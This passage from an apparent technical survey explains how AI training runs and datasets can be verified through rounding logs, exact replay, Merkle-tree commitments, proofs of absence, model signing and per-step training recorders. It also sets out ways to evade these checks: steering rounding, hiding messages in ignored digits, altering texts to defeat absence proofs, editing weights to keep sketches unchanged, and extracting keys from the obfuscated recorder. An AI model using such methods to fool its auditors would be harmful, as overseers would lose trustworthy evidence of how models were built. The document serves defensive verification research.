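The log for GPT-2 took up 18 to 22 megabytes per training step, and each step covered only 512 tokens. At the lower figure, the GPT-2 run of 8.8 billion tokens that Choi and colleagues used in 2023 would have produced about 310 terabytes of logs, for a model whose weights take up half a gigabyte. Almost all of the log is unnecessary, because the inspector had to correct only about 21 numbers per GPT-2 step, out of some 92 million log entries. But nobody has found a way to predict which entries will matter.

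Srivastava and colleagues point out that saving GPT-2's weights at every step would have taken over 140 times as much storage as the rounding log. But a developer can save weights less often, while the log has to cover every step that an inspector might replay on another type of chip. The method also slows training because it uses higher precision, and it has not yet been adapted to runs spread over many chips.

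The developer also gains a little freedom to cheat. If it knows which chip the inspector will use, it can find numbers that lie near a midpoint on both chips and choose which way to round them. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let the developer select among slight variants of an honestly trained model, and that it could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way. They leave a full analysis to later work.

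### Finding the first disputed step

Once honest replays agree exactly, hashes are enough to settle a dispute. Srivastava and colleagues have the developer hash the weights at regular intervals and store the hashes in a Merkle tree. When a customer suspects cheating, an inspector repeats the training with the rounding log and builds a second tree. If the roots match, the developer trained as promised. If not, the two sides search for the first checkpoint where their hashes differ, using a procedure that Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed for blockchains in 2019.

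Suppose there are eight checkpoints, and the developer cheated between the fifth and the sixth.

1. The roots differ, so the two sides disagree on at least one checkpoint.
2. They compare the hashes that cover checkpoints 1 to 4. These match, so the first difference lies in 5 to 8.
3. They compare the hashes that cover checkpoints 5 and 6. These differ, so the first difference is in one of the two.
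4. They compare the hashes of checkpoint 5. These match, so they first disagree on checkpoint 6.
5. A judge loads checkpoint 5, replays the training up to checkpoint 6, and sees whose hash comes out.

Each comparison halves the range, so a run with a million checkpoints would need about 20 comparisons. The judge replays only one interval. A developer that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit. The customer can also call in several inspectors, since one honest inspector is enough to expose any cheating.

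But that inspector has to repeat the whole training run. A customer might pay for this after a small fine-tuning job, but for the largest models it would double the cost of training. Replaying random intervals from the developer's own checkpoints is much cheaper, and it doesn't need the search because each replay tests a particular interval.

### Accepting small differences

An inspector can also accept an opened checkpoint that is close enough to the replayed one, without requiring an exact match. Proof-of-learning did this by setting a tolerance on the weights.

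*OVIG* sets the tolerance on the gradients instead, because operations such as capping large updates can shrink the effect of cheating on the weights. Before training starts, the customer or a third party runs the declared procedure on several types of chip and records how much the gradients differ. The record is a profile of percentiles rather than a single average, because cheating that strongly affects a few values might barely change an average but shows up among the largest differences. After training, the provider commits to its record, and a committee replays random intervals and rejects any whose gradient differences exceed the profile.

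In tests on language, image and diffusion models, the method detected every attempt to skip data, reuse old updates, lower the precision or tamper with the inputs. It also withstood attackers who knew the limits and tried to change particular answers without exceeding them. On a Qwen3 language model, saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced the provider's storage by a factor of 1,996. Verification then added 14.3% to the total computation, not counting the initial calibration.

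OVIG guarantees detection only when cheating pushes the gradients outside the profile. It does not cover attacks on the stored optimizer values. The committee has to see the data and weights of any interval it replays. The experiments adapted existing models and did not test training from scratch.

A tolerance can also produce false alarms. With a fixed training setup, OVIG wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. If the rate were 0.5% per interval, an inspector who replayed 300 honest intervals would have a 78% chance of rejecting at least one, so a single rejection could not count as proof of cheating under a treaty.

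Opening full checkpoints takes a lot of storage, so some researchers use compact fingerprints that change only slightly when the underlying numbers change slightly. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, fingerprints activations, the intermediate values a model computes while producing its answer. Another approach multiplies thousands of activations by a fixed table of random numbers and keeps only a few totals. Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* condenses weights in a similar way.

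These fingerprints are not binding in the way a hash is, because they deliberately accept nearby values. Badash and colleagues object that Ong and colleagues treat differences between chips as small enough to ignore without proving that this is safe against a deliberate attack. According to Cankaya, a developer could use the ignored digits to hide messages in a model's output, and the tolerance could also conceal software changes or extra work that the chips did alongside the declared work. Statistical tests can limit how much a developer hides this way but cannot rule it out.

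### Recording the order of operations

OVIG's designers chose a tolerance partly because they consider exact replay difficult to deploy in software tuned for speed. A developer would have to re-engineer every routine that its fleet uses and revalidate the result whenever a library, compiler or chip changed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede part of this. One of their proposals requires a modified version of Nvidia's communication library, which somebody would have to maintain as long as Nvidia keeps updating the original. Their proofs also need a hand-made description of each new chip's arithmetic.

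Cankaya replies that a developer can leave the software alone and record what determines the order of operations. For inference, this comes to five items:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the developer used
- how the developer divided the model among chips
- the versions of all software, including any custom routines
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Of these items, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as a single whole number. Cankaya ran two widely used inference programs unmodified. When all the items stayed the same, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different cards of the same type from two cloud companies. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, for which the software used a routine with a race condition.

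An inspector does not need the same chips to replay a computation. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding decision of four types of Nvidia chip. In a test on the attention part of a 4-billion-weight model, all 71 million intermediate values matched.

Such emulators depend on details that Nvidia does not fully publish, so Badash and colleagues worked them out by experiment. In one test, they had the chip add 1, −1 and a very small number, then made the small number smaller until it vanished from the result. This showed how many bits the chip keeps during addition. Their emulator reproduced 100,000 random matrix multiplications exactly, though they have not yet built it into a complete model.

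Exact records can expose hidden work. If a chip processes an undeclared request, the batch size changes, which may change the last digits of the declared output. But Cankaya found that batch size made no difference when a model read inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some newer routines are designed to give the same result for every batch size.

The reply is convincing for inference, but Cankaya did not test training. The backward pass and the sums between chips often involve races, and a developer can't record an order that the software never fixed. The developer would first have to remove the races, which would reduce performance by at least a few percent. It could then update its software freely, provided that it recorded each version and checked it for new races. This is less work than keeping one standard system across the whole fleet.

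### Keeping the software and the chips

To replay a step in 2036, an inspector needs the training state and a working copy of the system that ran it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that, before training, the developer commit to a specification of the chip type, the matrix algorithm, the version of the attention routine, the random seeds and the order of every sum between chips.

Compilers and library versions can both affect rounding, so the developer should archive the compiled programs and all their libraries, not just the source code, and include their hashes in the commitment. Cankaya found that Nvidia's compiler sometimes merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. Different versions of PyTorch, a common library for training models, add up some numbers in a different order. Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard PyTorch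 function could return different random numbers for the same seed, so they wrote their own replacement for the part of training that used it.

Chips are harder to preserve than files. A replay can use any working chip of the same type, but there may be few left after ten years. An emulator doesn't wear out, but people have to build it while the chips still work, because they need to run tests on them. Cankaya recorded one circuit's output for every possible 32-bit input, which filled a 4-gigabyte table, and also had to query Nvidia's library to find out which routine it uses for each matrix size.

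Emulation is also slow. Cankaya assumes a server processor that sustains about 16 trillion operations per second and expects emulation to make it at least ten times slower. Training the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If the run had 100,000 steps, emulating one step would take 1,000 such processors nearly three days, and emulating a sample of 300 would take them more than two years. With that hardware, an inspector could check a few steps, or single layers within them.

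If an emulated replay in 2036 doesn't match the recorded hash, the developer can blame the emulator. To prevent this, the developer and the inspector could replay some committed steps on both the emulator and the real chips before the chips go out of service, then cryptographically commit to the emulator.

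## Committing to training datasets, 2025 and 2026

A replay tests whether training on the recorded data produces the recorded weights. An author, a hospital or a court often just wants to know whether a particular text was in the training data. A dataset commitment should let the developer prove that a document is in the committed data, prove that it isn't, or show that a random sample is typical of the whole, without revealing the rest. An ordinary Merkle tree is enough for inclusion and sampling, but it can't prove that a document is absent.

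In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to prove absence as well. They began with the easier problem of committing to finished models.

### Signing a finished model

Many users download models from online collections called model hubs. A hub, or somebody who has broken into it, could replace a model's files with malicious ones. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted Sigstore, a system that programmers already use to sign open-source software:

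1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a newly made signing key. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes, so the publisher has no long-lived key to protect.
3. The publisher hashes the model's files and signs the hash.
4. Sigstore enters the signature, the certificate and the hash in a public append-only log. It returns an inclusion proof, which the publisher posts next to the model.

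Users recompute the hash to check that they have the same version as everyone else, and publishers can search the log for signatures they did not make. The log entry commits the publisher to the weights but contains no information about how it trained them.

Hashing takes nearly all the time. The software cuts large files into one-gigabyte chunks, hashes them in parallel, and then hashes the list of those hashes. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing one terabyte took 800 seconds. Saving the same file took 4,151 seconds, so hashing added 19% to the time. The files of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, total 2,276 gigabytes and took 1,941 seconds to hash. Signing and logging added less than a second.

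Hashing speed for the large files was limited by the disk rather than the hash function. The 30 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B fitted into the machine's memory and took about one second to hash, more than 20 times as fast per gigabyte as the 405B model. A developer that hashes a checkpoint while it is still in memory should therefore avoid most of the delay.

### Proving that a document is absent

Suppose a publisher asks whether a certain novel was in the training data. With an unsorted tree, the developer could prove the novel's absence only by opening every entry. Sorting the leaves avoids this. If a tree contains "apple", "cat", "house" and "tree" in alphabetical order, the developer can prove that "dog" is absent by opening "cat" and "house" and showing that they occupy places 2 and 3.

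This proof reveals two other entries. It also depends on honest sorting, because a developer that put "dog" after "tree" could prove both that "dog" is included and that it isn't.

Meiklejohn and colleagues avoid both problems with a tree in which a document's content determines its place. The map of North Korea worked similarly, with one leaf for every point in the country. The document tree has an astronomically large number of possible places, so it stores only the branches that lead to a document.

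The developer computes each document's place with a verifiable random function, which has a secret key and a public key. The developer uses the secret key to turn a document into a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct. Anyone can check the proof with the public key, but only the developer can compute the number. This secrecy is needed because a proof of absence reveals which nearby places are occupied. If each place were just the document's hash, a rival could hash well-known texts and see whether any of them belonged in those places. Each document has only one valid number, so the developer can't claim that the novel belongs in some other, empty place.

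The developer publishes the root and the public key together. A later query then works as follows:

1. A court sends the exact text of the novel.
2. The developer computes its place and proves that the place is correct.
3. If the novel is in the tree, the developer gives an inclusion proof. If not, it opens the last branching point on the way to that place and shows that neither branch leads there.
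4. The court checks the path against the root from 2026.

Salts in the leaves protect the text of the other documents. The rules would need to limit the number of queries, as with challenges to the North Korean map, because an inspector could otherwise try one known text after another.

Meiklejohn and colleagues measured performance using software developed for WhatsApp's registry of encryption keys. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. They describe tests with up to 10 billion entries but report results only up to 100 million, because larger trees did not fit into memory. They expect that a version using disk storage would handle billions.

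As with any commitment, it takes separate evidence to show that the developer really trained on this data, as Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge.

### One article and four possible leaves

A developer can make each leaf a source file, a document, a sequence of tokens or a batch. This choice determines what it can prove later. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the data processing in enough detail to follow a typical web article of about 1,500 tokens:

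1. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, saves the page in a large file together with many others.
2. The developer's software extracts the text. Filters remove spam, pages of unsuitable length and pages that aren't in English, which cuts 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.
3. A comparison of hashes removes exact copies and leaves 12.8 billion documents. A looser comparison removes near-copies and leaves 9.8 billion.
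4. Another program cuts out long passages that recur elsewhere, so the article may lose its footer.
5. Small trained models rate the article's topic and quality, which helps decide whether it enters the final mix and how often. With other sources added, the mix has 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens.
6. A tokenizer turns the text into tokens. Training programs commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into equal sequences of, say, 8,192 tokens, so the article may start in one sequence and finish in the next.
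7. About 500 such sequences form a batch of four million tokens, which the smaller Olmo 3 model uses in one training step.

| Leaf | What the developer can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | It had this file, or did not | That the article survived the filters, as only about 1 in 80 web documents did |
| Document | This exact text was in the dataset, or was not | When and how often the run used it |
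| Token sequence | Exactly what the model received, with its surroundings | That the article is absent |
| Batch | Which data belongs to a given step, for a replay | Anything about one article without revealing some 2,600 others |

Commitments to source files are useful for broad exclusions, such as showing that a developer never committed to a known archive of pirated books. Commitments to individual documents are better suited to exclusions that concern a single author or patient. But a tree with only one place for each text doesn't record how many times a training run uses it. In *Olmo 3*, 137 billion tokens of GitHub code became 409 billion in the final mix, so the average file appears about three times.

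Hashes of token sequences can't be used to prove that an article is absent from the training data, because an inspector who has only the article doesn't know what text surrounds it in the sequence and so can't compute the hash to look for. Liu and Sharma partly address this by adding a "rolling" hash that lets an inspector check any fragment of the training data.

A developer could combine the levels by committing to a tree of documents and, for each batch, a list of the document parts that filled each sequence. An inspector could then follow the article from its leaf to the training steps that used it, tokenize it and compare the tokens with those in the training sequences. Developers would have to keep these lists during the run. The training mixes released with *Olmo 3* are reconstructions of the data that the runs sampled, so even an unusually open developer assembled this record afterwards.

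### What counts as a typical sample

Sampling requires a tree with consecutively numbered leaves, because almost every position in the tree used for proofs of absence is empty. The developer could keep both trees. After seeing both roots, the inspector would draw random numbers, open those documents in the numbered tree, and ask for proofs that the other tree includes them. This would expose a developer that had left many documents out of the tree used for proofs of absence.

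A random sample of 1,000 documents is enough to estimate a share of 10% to within about two percentage points. But documents differ greatly in length. Academic PDFs make up 2% of the documents in the Olmo 3 mix but almost 14% of the tokens. An inspector who wants to know what the model mostly learned from should therefore draw random tokens and open the documents that contain them.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) labels each leaf with the document's source, its licence and a hash of how the developer processed it. The developer also commits to totals, such as the number of examples in each language. It can then prove in zero knowledge that every pass through the data respected a quota, without revealing which examples it used. The developer still writes the labels, so an inspector has to check a sample of them against the documents.

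### Copies that differ by a comma

A proof of absence applies only to an exact string of bytes. If the developer deletes one comma from the novel before committing, the altered text has a different place in the tree, so the original's place is empty and the proof of absence is valid. The developer doesn't have to know which texts people will ask about, because it could add a space to the end of every document in the dataset and then prove the absence of any original.

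Near-copies are also common without fraud. The looser comparison for Olmo 3 removed about three billion web documents, including copies on different sites that differed only in their headers or footers. An honest developer could therefore prove that a newspaper's own version of an article is absent from the training data even though the model learned from a copy on another site.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model can complete text that was deleted from its training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word after seeing the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40% of them. Some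 had near-copies in the data or overlapped with shorter passages, and others were predictable, such as counting sequences. A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, reduced the share to about 1%.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) defines a text as part of the training data if the data contains any version within a set distance of it, measured for example by the number of changed tokens. A tree of hashes can't check this rule efficiently. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,500-token article has 150 million versions that differ by one token. At 30 microseconds per version, the developer could prove them all absent in just over an hour. With two changed tokens, there are about 10^16 versions, which would take over 10,000 years.

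A better approach is to commit to fingerprints that similar documents share. Developers already use these to remove near-copies. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, removes exact copies by hash, uses MinHash to find candidate near-copies, and then counts the changes needed to turn one candidate into the other. MinHash condenses a document's overlapping token sequences into a short signature, so similar documents usually have partly matching signatures. A developer could build a tree over parts of these signatures. If asked about the novel, the developer would either open every document with a matching part or prove that there was none. Deleting a comma would no longer help hide the novel, although the developer would sometimes have to reveal unrelated documents.

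Even this would not stop a determined cheat. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reproduce a new blog post using training examples that shared no run of tokens with the post above a chosen length. They conclude that no length is safe, because whoever builds the dataset can tailor it to the target text. A proof of absence can therefore support an honest developer's claim that a specific text was not in the training data, but it can't show that the model never learned the content.

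### Fixing the format, the order and the code

The same visible text can be stored as different bytes, which produce different hashes. In UTF-8, for example, the letter é takes two bytes as a single character and three as an e with a separate accent. *zkSBOM* (2026), which uses trees with private proofs of absence for lists of software components, therefore requires both sides to test for membership using the encoding the developer committed to.

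The developer and the inspector need to agree on such rules before the commitment. Otherwise, the developer could wait for the inspector's question and then choose a format in which the novel's place was empty. The rules should cover accents, spaces, line endings and the arrangement of any labels. They would also defeat the extra-space trick, because an inspector who opened random documents could reject any that broke the rules. They would not expose a missing comma, because the altered text still follows them.

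The order of the data matters for a similar reason. *OVIG* hashes each piece together with its position, so a developer can't rearrange the pieces later. The signing software from Meiklejohn and colleagues hashes the files in a folder in alphabetical order. Its chunk size must also stay the same, because changing it changes the final hash. The seed that Choi and colleagues derive from a dataset also changes if the documents are reordered.

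Fixed text formats are not enough if nobody can reproduce the processing. In November 2026, *SwaFlow* (2026), a set of experimental language models, used the data published for Olmo 3. The web portion marked repeated passages for the user to remove but didn't explain how to remove them, so *SwaFlow* left them in. This affected only 1.63% of the text but 14.3% of the documents. It did not harm the paper's comparisons, which were all among its own models. But an inspector who rebuilt a dataset this way would find the wrong hash for one document in seven, even if the developer was honest.

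The developer should therefore commit to the code that extracts, filters and tokenizes text, including its exact versions and settings. The commitment also has to include the small models that rate documents, since their weights affect what stays in the dataset. The Olmo 3 team processed scanned or complicated PDFs with several versions of its text-recognition software, and used a simpler program when that failed, so the inspector would need to know which program handled each file.

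If the developer has committed to the raw pages and the code, an inspector could pick a page at random and repeat the filtering. This would also test whether the developer had quietly removed pages and blamed the filters. But some decisions depend on more than one page. If the developer dropped a page as a duplicate, it has to open the version it kept, and a page's quality rank depends on the scores of all the others. Balan and colleagues found that existing pipelines did not make this stage between raw data and training set fully verifiable.

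### Who signs models and data in 2026

Some large companies now sign the models they release. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints that it publishes on Hugging Face, a popular model hub, though IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype, built by Google and its hub Kaggle, that signs models automatically on upload. Signing was rare among ordinary publishers, at least until recently. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the hub's older signing option.

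Many users run quantized versions of a model instead of the signed files, and other people make these versions by storing the weights with fewer bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular collections of quantized models and found none with enough information to recreate a file exactly from the original weights. In four collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main quantized files from the published details alone. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched bit for bit. One of those settings was the compiler's merging of multiplications and additions, which can also prevent an exact replay.

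Dataset commitments are mostly proposals. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a signed list of hashes for every model and expects the same method to work for datasets once suitable software exists. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a training platform that hashes the datasets itself and signs the record, so users have to trust the platform's operator instead of the developer's account.

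*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an internet standard with a signed Merkle root for training data. Its hashes are unsalted, so they would not protect documents from guessing, and it offers only proofs of inclusion, so it could not prove that a document was absent from the data. The draft was one person's submission, had not been adopted as a standard, and was due to expire in October 2026. Some of its sample records have names that start with "gpt4", but these are examples of the format, not commitments by OpenAI.

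Only 7.1% of the 1.92 million Hugging Face models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) listed a training dataset. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write that developers rarely tie claims about training data cryptographically to the models they describe. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers has not obviously increased openness. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German comparison of 39 models, developers that had signed the code scored 45% for openness about training and data. Other developers scored 51%, possibly because more of them release their weights.

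No frontier developer appears to have published a commitment to its training data, although one could have time-stamped a root privately. Legal risk is a more likely reason than computing time, since a published root would make it harder for a developer facing a copyright claim to hand over an edited dataset. Computing time is probably not an obstacle because, at the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, building a tree over all 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mix would take about an hour if the storage kept up.

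## Committing to every training step, 2026

An inspector can connect a committed dataset to a finished model by replaying parts of the training. But when checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, each replay takes a thousand steps, so the inspector can run only a few.

If the developer commits to its training state at every step, the inspector can replay single steps instead of whole segments. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, replaying four of the 18 segments at random would take 22% of the training compute and have a 22% chance of including the one segment that a developer had tampered with. If the tampering affected all thousand steps of that segment, a hundred single steps drawn at random from the whole run would have a 99.7% chance of including at least one tampered step. Replaying them would take 0.6% of the training compute.

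A record of every step proves little unless someone tests it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for pricing training data, describes a hash chain that lists the documents in each batch and a commitment to the weights after each step, but it includes no test of whether the training followed these entries. *OVIG* includes replays, but the provider commits only after training, so it has the whole run to prepare a false record.

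Two designs from 2026 make commitments during the training run and also test the training steps. Liu and Sharma published *Training Witnesses* in September and have run their design on models with up to 2 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a plan in June for models two hundred times larger, but have so far measured only some of its parts.

### What each record contains

Liu and Sharma wanted researchers to be able to show which data they had trained a model on, and that this data did not include the test questions. Reviewers can't afford to retrain every model, so the trainer's own computer does most of the checking. A small program called the recorder runs alongside the training software.

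Before training, the recorder hashes the starting weights, the optimizer values and the compiled program that performs one update. It also measures the size of that program, because a developer could otherwise hide a dataset inside it. At every step, the recorder then does the following:

1. It computes a short summary of the weights, called a sketch, and hashes the optimizer values and the data batch.
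2. The chips perform the update. The recorder adds a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new optimizer values.
3. It hashes the record so far together with a secret, and turns the result into a random number. In 1% of steps, this number selects the step for a replay.
4. For a selected step, it restores the old state and runs the registered update program again on the same batch. It compares the sketch and all the optimizer values with the recorded ones. It also picks one weight at random and records both its original and its replayed value.
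5. It adds the hash of the previous record, signs the new one and replaces the signing key, much as Schneier and Kelsey's logs did in 1998.

The developer learns whether a step will be replayed only after the recorder has fixed its result, so it can't limit its cheating to the 99% of steps that aren't replayed. It also can't try several versions of a step until one avoids replay, because the recorder changes its secret after each use. A developer could still abandon a run when a cheated step is selected for replay and start again, so the rules treat an abandoned run as a failure. Large runs often crash, so a version for them would need a rule on restarts.

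An inspector can check the finished record without AI chips. One processor core is enough to verify the signatures, confirm that each entry starts from the state in which the previous one ended, and check that the steps were selected correctly from the random numbers. The inspector then computes the sketch of the final model and looks for it in the record. The replays took place during training on the developer's own chips, so the inspector does not have to reproduce those chips' rounding years later.

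The inspector does need the starting weights. Otherwise a developer could train on forbidden data first and register the result as its starting point.

To make the data searchable, the recorder uses a second kind of hash on every run of L consecutive tokens in each batch. It treats the tokens as the digits of a large number and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed prime. To move along by one token, it only has to remove the first digit, shift the others and add the new one. An inspector can compute the same number for a suspected passage and search the record for it, which tests for absence as well as presence. These hashes have no salt, so anyone with the record can test guesses about the data. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard does this on purpose, comparing the hashes with known text collections and naming those it finds. A company that wanted to keep its choice of public texts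 secret would have to withhold this part of the record.

### The weight sketch

Hashing every weight at every step would slow training down. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing the adaptation of existing models. The system reduces the delay by splitting large arrays into chunks and hashing them in parallel on the AI chips. Liu and Sharma hash much less data because they first condense the weights by multiplying them with fixed random numbers, which AI chips are built to do.

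Take a row of three weights, a, b and c, and one list of fixed numbers: 2/7, 3/7 and 6/7. The sketch of the row is

```
(2a + 3b + 6c) / 7
```

If someone secretly raises a by 0.7, the sketch rises by 0.2. To hide a change, they have to alter a second weight so that the two effects cancel. For example, raising a by 3 and lowering b by 2 leaves the sketch unchanged. A second list of numbers would give a second total, and a hidden change would then have to cancel in both totals, which takes at least three weights.

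Mathematicians call such a list a direction, and they call multiplying the weights by it a projection. For a weight matrix θ, the recorder computes θQ, where the columns of Q are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, so none repeats what another measures. The recorder then hashes the resulting totals. Liu and Sharma prove that with l random directions, a change that leaves a row's totals unchanged must alter at least l + 1 of its weights. A row in a very large model may have 16,384 weights. A sketch 1% as long has 164 totals, so a hidden change must alter at least 165 weights.

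Training on an undeclared batch changes many weights by amounts that are unlikely to cancel out, so the totals change. Even if the developer corrected the totals, a replay would expose the wrong optimizer values, which the recorder compares in full. The recorder replays about 1% of steps, so each step trained on an undeclared batch has about a 1% chance of being discovered.

The guarantee is much weaker against somebody who edits the weights directly and leaves the optimizer values correct. The sketch has fewer totals than the row has weights, so it is always possible to change the weights without changing any of the totals. The recorder replays one step in a hundred and examines one weight each time. If such an edit touched only 1% of the weights in every row, the recorder would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it in a given step. This check would almost never find an edit to a single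 row.

Liu and Sharma therefore tried to build such an edit. They took a model with 100 million weights and trained it to behave differently on chosen 64-token passages, while trying to keep its sketch and its behaviour on ordinary text the same. They also removed the part of each update that would have altered the sketch. Every edited model they reported still had a measurably different sketch, and large changes on the chosen passages came with damage to the model's ordinary behaviour. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one method of attack on one small model.

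The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results. In the tests, Liu and Sharma compared the totals directly and ignored differences below about one part in 100,000. Any difference in the totals changes their hash, so an inspector who computes the final sketch on another type of chip may need the totals as well as the hash.

### Detecting added data

In the main tests, Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training sequences, spread evenly over the run. By replaying 1% of steps, they detected nearly every attack large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. Detection rates closely matched the theory. When they ran the memorization test that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023 on the same attacks, it could not reliably detect added sequences. Replaying the altered step, however, gives the wrong result whatever the added sequence was.

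Under the usual sampling rule, a developer that alters 10 steps has a 10% chance of being caught, rising to 63% for 100 steps and 95% for 300.

The chance of catching a developer depends on how many steps it alters, not on how much data it adds. A long novel has about 130,000 tokens. A developer that spread it over 300 steps would probably be caught. But with batches of four million tokens, as in Olmo 3, the whole novel fits into one step, and the chance falls to 1%. Replaying 10% of the steps would raise the chance to 10% but require more computation. The method can therefore expose a developer that trains on undeclared data throughout a run, but it can't establish whether a particular book was in the data.

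Training a model with 2.02 billion weights, split across two H100 chips, took at most 19% longer with the recorder and used at most 11% more chip memory. In a small test, the training losses were identical with and without it. The chips in such a run spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, and the recorder does much of its copying during those waits. If the same slowdown held for a $100 million run, the recorder would add at most $19 million to the cost.

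### A program the developer must not alter

The recorder runs on a machine the developer controls. Anyone who extracted the recorder's secrets could sign false records and predict which steps it would replay. Liu and Sharma therefore ship part of it as an obfuscated program, whose code is scrambled so that the machine's owner can run it but can't work out the keys inside. They assume that the developer can't imitate this program, copy code out of it or modify it without spoiling the record.

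Such assumptions have a poor history. *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (2020) describes public contests in 2017 and 2019 in which designers submitted obfuscated programs with a standard cipher's key hidden inside. Attackers extracted the key from every program in between a few days and several weeks, and training a large model can take longer than that.

Liu and Sharma tested their own program by asking an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a valid record for a model with undeclared training data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They don't claim that this was a professional security audit or that the program is fully secure. The recorder is also vulnerable because it shares a running Python environment with the developer's code, and they describe its protection against interference as "best-effort".

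This may be good enough for a research leaderboard, where a cheat gains little. A company hiding a violation of the law, or a state hiding a violation of a treaty, could have specialists work for months on breaking the recorder before training began. Sending the records to the inspector during the run, as the leaderboard requires, prevents a developer from using a key it extracts in 2030 to rewrite the record of 2026. It doesn't help if the developer breaks the recorder before training starts. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of the obfuscated program, but they measured speed and memory only for the obfuscated program.

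### From the opening commitment to the first step

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the inspector's own secret to determine which steps to test and a network tap to provide evidence that the developer didn't write, so the inspector doesn't have to trust a program on the developer's machine. They mainly want to check the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies stricter rules to models trained with more than about 10^25 operations, but regulators have to rely on the developer's own figure.

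Before training, the developer publishes one value:

```
h = H( H(specification), root(dataset), root(starting weights) )
```

The specification describes one complete training step, including the model's layers, their sizes, and the details needed to replay the step exactly, such as the order of every sum. The inspector receives only a hash of the specification, so the model's design stays secret.

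At this point the commitment is only a statement of intent. A first-step test connects it to real work:

1. After the developer has published h, the inspector picks random positions in the dataset.
2. The developer assembles a batch from the items at those positions and performs one full training step on it, beginning with the committed weights.
3. It proves that every item belongs at its position under the dataset's root and that the step followed the specification.
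4. The resulting weights become the first link of a hash chain.

The developer can't prepare this step in advance, because it doesn't know which items the inspector will pick. If its real training program differs from the specification, the result will be wrong. A developer that passes has shown that it holds the committed data and weights and can carry out the declared procedure, but it could still follow a different procedure from the second step on.

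### Six arrays in every layer

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer receives an array of numbers, turns it into three arrays (queries, keys and values), combines these in the attention operation, and passes a result to the next layer. During training, the developer computes a Merkle root for six arrays in every layer at every step: the input, the queries, the keys, the values, the attention output and the layer's output. The developer also commits to the gradients and the new weights.

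These roots allow the inspector to test a very small part of a step, such as the calculation of the keys in layer 57, without replaying the rest. They also have to fit together. The root of one layer's output must equal the root of the next layer's input, and the weights after a step must follow from the old weights and the gradients by the declared optimizer rule. Each step then adds a link to the chain:

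```
link(t) = H( link(t−1), C(t), tap(t), t )
```

Here t is the step number, C(t) is the commitment to its weights and arrays, and tap(t) is a hash of the network traffic during the step.

Before training, the inspector also chooses a secret random seed and publishes a commitment to it. When the run is over, the inspector signs the last link, which fixes the whole chain, and only then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and array entries the developer has to prove, so the developer can't know them in advance and the inspector can't change them after looking at the chain. The developer then recomputes the chosen parts from stored weights and can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they match without revealing them. In *zkLLMPoT*, however, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every step of a large language model's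 training this way.

To check one matrix multiplication, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would test 4,605 random entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of every test missing them would be about 10^−20. Sampling the training steps is the weaker part of the scheme. An inspector who tests 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing a developer that falsified 1% of the run's steps. But if the developer falsified a single step in a run of 100,000, the inspector has only a 1% chance of finding it, the same as with Liu and Sharma's recorder.

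### Matching the record with the network

The developer has produced every value so far and could have invented arrays that are fully consistent with each other, but the taps make this harder.

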